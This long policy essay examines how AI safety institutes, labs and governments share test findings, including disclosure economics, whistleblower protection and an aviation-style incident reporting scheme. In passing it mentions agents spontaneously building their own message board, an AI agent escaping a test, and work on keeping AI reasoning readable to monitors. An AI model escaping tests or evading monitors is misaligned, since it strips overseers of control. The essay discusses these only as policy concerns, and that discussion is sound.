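Until September, Britain and the United States had shared more with each other than with anyone else. In April 2024, they agreed to develop a common approach to testing and carry out at least one joint exercise on a public model, according to IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI*. Late that year, the two countries' institutes went further by jointly testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and they published reports on both.

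Other countries take part through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), they promised to share research findings, results from their own evaluations, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools "as appropriate". In December 2025, the network removed "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

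The clearest examples of what members have shared are three joint tests:

- In November 2024, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, on several languages and on whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text.
- In early 2025, they checked whether the safeguards of two models, from Google and the French company Mistral, worked in ten languages. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English.
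- In mid-2025, they tested AI agents for leaking sensitive information, committing fraud and hacking.

The first exercise showed that small differences in method could change a model's results, so a government that receives only a score from another country could easily misread it.

All three exercises used models that were already public. There is no public evidence that the network as a whole has shared an unreleased model, the results of testing one, or a list of ways to bypass a lab's safeguards. Pairs of members may exchange such things privately, as the British and American institutes have done.

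### A three-tier proposal

Thurnherr suggests that before sharing information with the network, the British and American institutes ask whether it contains a company's sensitive research, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. The answers put the information into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Answers to the two questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
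| Share by default | Both no | Lessons on how to run an institute, standards for tests and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | At least one unclear, neither yes | Early research results, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed test methods, test results for released models |
| Share only under high trust | At least one yes | Access to unreleased models and results from testing them, model weights, algorithmic secrets, detailed reports of cyberattacks on labs |

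The institutes would gain from sharing the first tier. If countries agree on standards, labs face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. Other institutes can also build on British and American work instead of repeating it. The main risk of sharing too much is that a lab stops confiding in the institute that passed on its secrets.

Detailed test methods are in the middle tier because a technique that brings out a model's dangerous abilities for a tester would also work for a criminal. Thurnherr also warns that sharing can make research too uniform. If every institute adopts UK AISI's tests, they will all miss the same problems.

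Information in the top tier stays out of the network, but an institute might still share it with a particular ally. This arrangement assumes that Britain and the United States both have early access and decide together what everyone else can know. Thurnherr recognised that they might lose this advantage. Britain partly lost it in September 2026, because the White House treated it as one of the countries that could wait.

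### A biological-weapons finding

Suppose UK AISI tests an American model a month before launch and finds that the model gives people with little training real help towards making a biological weapon. Under Thurnherr's proposal, this finding belongs in the top tier because the model is unreleased. Britain could tell the United States and perhaps another close ally, but Kenya, a member of the network, would not be told.

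Once the lab released the model, the finding would move down to the middle tier. This works well for an ordinary benchmark score, which is most valuable to the lab's rivals before launch, but badly for a warning, which is most useful before the public can use the model. With a month's notice, Kenyan officials could ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders more carefully. Also, the details of how the model helped would be just as dangerous after launch as before.

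Other countries would have reason to want the warning even if the lab cancelled the launch, because a finding about one lab's model helps predict what its competitors' next models will be able to do. Kimi K3's hacking results suggest that a rival can catch up within months, though the gap in biology may be different.

The best solution is to divide the finding into parts. Kenya needs the conclusion, the testers' confidence in it and the expected release date. It doesn't need the questions, the model's answers or the lab's description of its filters, and those should stay with the few people repairing the safeguards. Thurnherr calls for finer categories of this kind and notes that results are much more sensitive on some topics than on others.

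Sharing the conclusion also carries some risk. Thurnherr points out that a criminal who learns that a model could help with a particular attack might then have a reason to seek unauthorised access to it. Britain could reduce this risk by not naming the model or the lab, but there are so few frontier labs that a well-informed recipient might guess which one is involved.

### The third-party rule

Under the third-party rule, a long-standing practice among intelligence agencies, an agency that receives information from another can't pass it to anyone else without the supplying agency's consent. If MI6 gives the CIA a report and the CIA wants to show it to Germany, the CIA must ask MI6 first. MI6 might refuse because the report would identify an informant, or agree to a shorter version without the identifying details.

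Governments follow the rule more because they need each other's information than because courts enforce it. In May 2017, after a bomb killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester, The New York Times published photographs of evidence that British investigators had shared with the United States. The Manchester police stopped passing information to their American partners and resumed within about a day, after receiving new assurances. They could punish the leak quickly because the Americans wanted more information.

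Sharing information without conditions can cause serious harm. Canadian police gave US authorities inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, without the usual written limits on its use. In 2002, the United States sent Arar to Syria, where he was tortured. A Canadian public inquiry later cleared him and found that the American decision had very likely relied on the police information. An AI institute could cause a similar but less terrible problem if it shared an early, uncertain test result without such limits and another government used it to ban a model.

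Courts can also override the originator's wishes. In 2010, the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising US intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The foreign secretary had argued that publication would damage intelligence sharing, but a US court had already made similar findings public. Parliament restricted such disclosures in 2013.

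### A lab as originator

A lab could ask for the same right in its testing agreement, so that UK AISI would need the lab's consent before sharing anything with CAISI or the Japanese institute. The lab's strongest way to enforce this would be to refuse to provide its next model. Its legal position would be weaker, because a contract with Britain would not bind Japan and suing a foreign government is difficult.

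Deciding what the lab originated would also be harder. The lab clearly supplies its own documents and the model, but UK AISI writes the test questions and reaches the conclusions. If UK AISI needed the lab's consent to share those conclusions, the lab could stop Britain from warning an ally about a dangerous product. An intelligence agency can also have selfish reasons for refusing consent, but it isn't usually trying to sell the thing the warning is about.

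A better agreement would let the lab control who learns about its documents, its training methods and any unfixed weakness in its safeguards, while leaving the institute free to share its conclusions with named governments. The lab could have a day or two to point out any trade secrets in those conclusions before the institute sends them. If there were an immediate danger to life, the institute could send the warning without waiting for this review and tell the lab at the same time.

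US intelligence agencies already have a similar exception. A 2015 directive requires them to warn the intended victims when they learn of a credible and specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap people. In March 2024, the United States warned Russia, an adversary, under this policy about a planned attack in Moscow. Gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall there later that month.

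Passing a secret through a second government can give it more legal protection. US classification rules presume that disclosing information a foreign government supplied in confidence would damage national security. If UK AISI gave CAISI a confidential list of weaknesses in Anthropic's filters, US officials might be able to classify the list and refuse a journalist's request for it on that basis. If Anthropic sent CAISI the same list directly, the list would normally have only the legal protection for business secrets. But classification would prevent uncleared CAISI staff from using the list.

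In practice, the US government already has much of the control that a lab would want as originator. Although it did not build Mythos 5.1, its September request covered who could test such models and when. CNBC also reported in July that the government must approve the labs' early-access partners, a requirement that The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* links to a programme called Gold Eagle. If CNBC is right, a lab can refuse to let Britain pass its secrets on, but the US government might not let the lab share them with Britain at all.

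## Which incentives distort what gets shared?

A lab that trusts officials to keep its secrets may still want to hide bad news from them, and it can sometimes gain by exaggerating. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, in which investors know less about a company's business than the company does and have to work out what it means when the company withholds information.

### Why silence looks bad

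In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that nearly every company should disclose what it knows if outsiders can verify the information and sharing it costs nothing. Suppose every lab has tested its newest model and scored the worst danger it found from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. Each lab wants officials to think its model's danger is small. Officials can check any score a lab reveals, and they assume a silent lab has the average score of all the silent labs.

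If every lab stayed silent, officials would assume each had the average score of 50, so every lab below 50 would gain by revealing its score. The remaining silent labs would average 75, so those between 50 and 75 would then reveal theirs too. This would continue until the only silent labs left were those with the worst possible score, which would gain nothing by disclosing it. Economists call this process unravelling.

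Now suppose that disclosure hurts a lab as much as 10 extra points of severity would, perhaps because it delays a launch. Labs above some threshold T stay silent, and their average score is (T + 100)/2. A lab at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so T + 10 = (T + 100)/2, which gives T = 80. The worst fifth of labs stay silent. Officials correctly assume that these labs average 90, but can't tell a lab that scores 81 from one that scores 100.

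Ronald Dye described another obstacle in 1985: some companies have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Suppose disclosure is free but half the labs never ran the test. Their models would average 50, and a lab that did run the test and got a terrible score can hide among them. The threshold is the score that equals the average for all silent labs:

T = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (1 − T/100) × (T + 100)/2] ÷ [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − T/100)]

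The solution is T = 100 × (2 − √2), or about 59. Officials therefore estimate a silent lab's score at about 59, even if its true score is 95.

The table applies the same formulas, which Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out for companies and investors, to two further cases.

| Situation | Labs with a finding stay silent above | Share of those labs that stay silent | What officials assume about a silent lab |
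|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure costs 10 points, every lab has a finding | 80 | 20% | 90 |
| Disclosure costs 20 points, every lab has a finding | 60 | 40% | 80 |
| Disclosure is free, one lab in ten has no finding | 76 | 24% | 76 |
| Disclosure is free, half the labs have no finding | 59 | 41% | 59 |

Requiring labs to run specified tests could lead them to disclose bad news even without a duty to report the results, because fewer labs could plausibly have nothing to report. Today, officials often can't tell how hard a lab has looked for problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

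The cost of disclosure varies from lab to lab, and outsiders have to guess it. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) build this uncertainty into a single model, which treats a company with nothing to disclose as having an infinite cost. They show that if the worst outcomes are extreme enough, silence can look so alarming that companies disclose despite the cost. This might apply to AI, where a finding about biological weapons could be far worse than a typical one, but a scale that stops at 100 rules out outcomes that extreme.

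Companies also reveal more bad news than the simpler models predict. Smith suggests that some want a reputation for being forthcoming and others fear lawsuits if they delay. A penalty for concealment works like a reward for disclosure, which is one argument for the reporting laws.

Officials may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which people with private information revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Officials rarely get such feedback, because a finding that a lab hides may never come out.

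### Contracts and official favour

The US government both tests and buys the labs' models. Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that purchasing could turn the June 2026 order's voluntary testing into a requirement. An agency could first give bidders credit for taking part, then refuse bids from companies that don't. The government's security review for cloud services, FedRAMP, began as guidance and became a practical condition of selling to federal agencies. Labs without government contracts could also face this pressure through customers that have them.

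The administration has already linked contracts to cooperation in a related area. According to Tillipman, the June memorandum NSPM-11 tells defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its AI policies. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the testing framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a lab must take part to find out whether its model counts as covered.

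These incentives encourage labs to take part but not to volunteer bad news. A lab that hopes to sell a model to the Defense Department has reason to show officials the model's strengths and describe its failures only briefly. This is an inference from the incentives, as there is no public case of a lab hiding a test result to win a contract.

The labs present their cooperation as support for good policy. Altman posted that the June order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step for American leadership in AI. Tillipman also gives less flattering reasons unrelated to sales: the companies could help write the terms, and agreeing to voluntary testing is the best argument against compulsory testing.

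### Delay and liability

A lab that reports a danger before it has a fix gives officials a reason to delay the launch. Anyone harmed later could also use the report as evidence that the lab knew. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that developers, evaluators and governments would therefore suppress information. They suggested safe harbours, rules that protect an organisation from some legal consequences if it reports a risk early.

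Uber is a well-documented case from outside AI. In 2016, hackers stole data on about 57 million of its users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, had them sign non-disclosure agreements and did not tell the commission. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the investigation.

The 2023 theft from OpenAI's internal messaging system is more relevant but harder to interpret. According to The New York Times, executives did not announce the theft because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. These reasons may have been honest, but OpenAI made that judgment without the FBI, which might have wanted to check whether the hacker was working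 for another country.

In the GPT-5.6 case, OpenAI replied that delaying a model also harms the people who would use it to defend computer systems. A lab can sincerely believe this and also have a commercial reason to believe it.

### Advantage over rivals

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI adopted a policy that allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

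Even with those conditions, such a rule rewards a lab for telling officials that other companies' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic argued this way after the government cut off Fable 5, reporting that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The evidence may be sound, but officials should expect labs to look harder for such results than for results showing that their own model is more dangerous than others.

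Rivalry also gives labs a reason to hide good news. Smith explains that a company tends to stay quiet when its good news would also encourage competitors. If a lab reveals that a cheaper training method works, rivals learn that the method is worth looking for, even if they get no details.

A private report to the government should avoid most of this problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies can give officials commercially sensitive information at little risk if the government keeps it secure. After the thefts from OPM and the bank regulator, a lab could reasonably doubt that the government will. Officials can't easily tell when a lab is using this doubt as an excuse to withhold information.

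### The gain from exaggeration

The theory of unravelling applies only to claims that outsiders can check. A claim that a model is too dangerous to release can attract attention, investors and customers before outsiders have tested it.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse, and presented the delay as an experiment in responsible publication. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping its work and spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing it. OpenAI released the full model that November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning made a modest model famous, though the lack of observed misuse doesn't prove that the worry was insincere.

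Critics also suspect labs of exaggerating danger to get rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported California's SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from its most demanding requirements.

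The June 2026 order may give labs another reason to exaggerate. It directs CISA to help agencies and critical infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A lab could therefore gain customers, as well as scrutiny, by persuading officials that its model is exceptionally good at hacking.

The Fable 5 episode has probably made exaggerating a danger less attractive to labs, because a lab that does so now risks losing the product. Independent tests like UK AISI's also make exaggeration less useful.

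### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Governments can make labs less candid by punishing what they say. In early 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. Tillipman writes that the dispute also led to a government-wide order to stop using the company's technology.

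By June, a court had temporarily blocked both the designation and the ban, according to Tillipman. Later rulings split because the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to HSF Kramer, the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

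The government imposed a heavy penalty on Anthropic after the company insisted on limits to the use of its product, and one court considered part of this to be punishment for speech. The dispute was about contract terms and public statements, and the record does not show that the government punished Anthropic for reporting a dangerous test result.

The effect on other labs is an inference. Tillipman argues that every other frontier developer saw the consequences of defying the government, and that this helps explain why they welcomed the June order. That is plausible, but they had other reasons to welcome it. Anthropic kept briefing officials during the dispute, about Mythos in the spring and cryptography in the summer. This suggests that the designation did not stop it from sharing serious findings, although a company in trouble with the government has a special reason to be helpful.

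The appeals ruling might affect what labs share about how they update, monitor or switch off models that the government uses. If a lab's control over its models can count as a security risk, its lawyers may advise engineers to say less about these details, which officials would need in an emergency.

Labs may have drawn similar lessons from the June export-control order, which followed another company's report of a weakness, and from Collin Burns's removal from CAISI, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic.

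### The OpenAI dismissals

Much of what governments learn about a lab starts when an employee decides to mention a problem. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 all worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

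OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR.

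The researchers give a different account for each person. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, says that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still developing its policies during the work. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable to monitors. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

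OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information for an article on OpenAI's Astra model.

OpenAI might have found real breaches of its rules, and Korbak might still have believed that he was doing his job, which was to talk to METR. OpenAI has not published its findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. A full account might expose confidential information or the employees' private affairs.

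The dispute's effect on remaining staff depends more on what they believe than on who is right. Korbak et al., who are parties to the dispute, write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Nobody has published a survey testing this claim, but an employee who can't tell which conversation with an evaluator might get them fired has a clear reason to share less.

The three asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would also help the company, because a clear rule would be easier to enforce. They also asked it to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

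### Whistleblower protection

An employee who thinks a lab is hiding a danger can go to the authorities, but US federal law gives them little protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. Much of what worries lab employees, such as releasing a model after a hurried test, may not be illegal.

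Contracts can also discourage employees from speaking up. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns.

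Retaliation is also difficult to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one in her position could prove retaliation, and that employees still at the company will notice.

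California's SB 53 offers more protection. It covers employees who reasonably believe that a lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, and large labs must provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer on another team who noticed the same danger might not qualify. A report to CAISI would probably count as a report to a federal authority, but a conversation with METR would not.

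British law can protect an employee who reports a likely danger to someone's health or safety, whether or not it involves a crime. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The US Congress was still considering whistleblower proposals that month.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments that included sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the companies had done. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and question, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the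 rest by discussion with the other authors.

The average company met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Four of the questions dealt with sharing information:

| Question | Companies that met the criterion |
|---|---|
| Had it joined a forum or mechanism for sharing information? | 16 of 16 |
| Did it share information with other companies? | 9 of 16 |
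| Did the forum or mechanism share information on risks? | 7 of 16 |
| Did it share non-public information with the government? | 2 of 16 |

All 16 met the easiest criterion because they belonged to NIST's AI safety consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the government criterion, through their 2024 testing agreements with CAISI. Testimony to Congress and sales to agencies did not count.

Companies seem to have been more willing to join a forum than to share anything difficult in it. However, a company that briefed officials but published nothing about it would score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that make public promises should show publicly how they keep them.

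The problem is clearest in the results on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Some may have had weak security, while others may have withheld details that could help thieves. The paper reports averages of both 17% and 22.9% for this commitment, but only 17% is consistent with its scores for individual companies.

The results are also two years old. By the same standard, the agreements CAISI announced in May 2026 would probably raise the number of companies sharing with the government to four, by adding Google and Microsoft. The low score in 2024 may therefore have partly reflected how few companies the government had signed up, not only the companies' reluctance to share.

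### Aviation's reporting system

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

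The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call to ask for details, then remove the person's name and send back the part of the form that identifies them. The analysts publish the anonymous report in a database and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards.

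The immunity is limited. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person:

- filed a report within ten days
- broke the rule by mistake, without committing a crime or causing an accident
- had not shown a lack of qualification or competence
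- had no other violation in the previous five years

The system has received more than two million reports and now gets about 100,000 in a typical year. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The reports have led to thousands of safety alerts. They can't show how often a mistake happens, because people choose whether to report, but they reveal hazards that nobody had thought to ask about.

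A similar system for AI would have more trouble protecting anonymity and trade secrets. Removing a name and a flight number usually hides who made a mistake, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. With only a handful of frontier labs, a report that a thousand agents had built their own message board would have identified OpenAI at once to many people in the industry. An accurate account of an AI incident might also reveal how a lab trains its agents, whereas an account of a confused approach to a runway contains no trade secrets.

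Aviation immunity also protects individuals who make honest mistakes. Some of the most important facts about a lab concern its deliberate decisions, such as shortening a test to meet a launch date, and a regulator would not want to excuse those just because the lab reported them. Immunity also matters more to pilots, because they know how the FAA could otherwise punish them. A US lab has less to gain from a promise that officials will not fine it, because they have little power to do so outside a few states. It would care more about protection from lawsuits and from sudden orders like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

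Rivalry gives AI labs different incentives from airlines. Airlines compete, but a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them, and none gains much by keeping a navigation hazard secret. Labs also have some interest in preventing each other's accidents, since a disaster caused by one could bring strict rules for all. But a lab that reports a near miss also tells its competitors where its research is going.

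The neutral recipient and the protection for individuals are the parts of the aviation system that would transfer best. If an AI agent escaped a test, an engineer at any lab could report it to a body with no power to punish anyone, and that body could pass on a general warning without the technical details. The government would have to stop other agencies from demanding the original reports, and labs would have to promise not to dismiss people for reporting incidents. The body could also wait until several labs had reported similar incidents, which would hide the source better but delay the warning.
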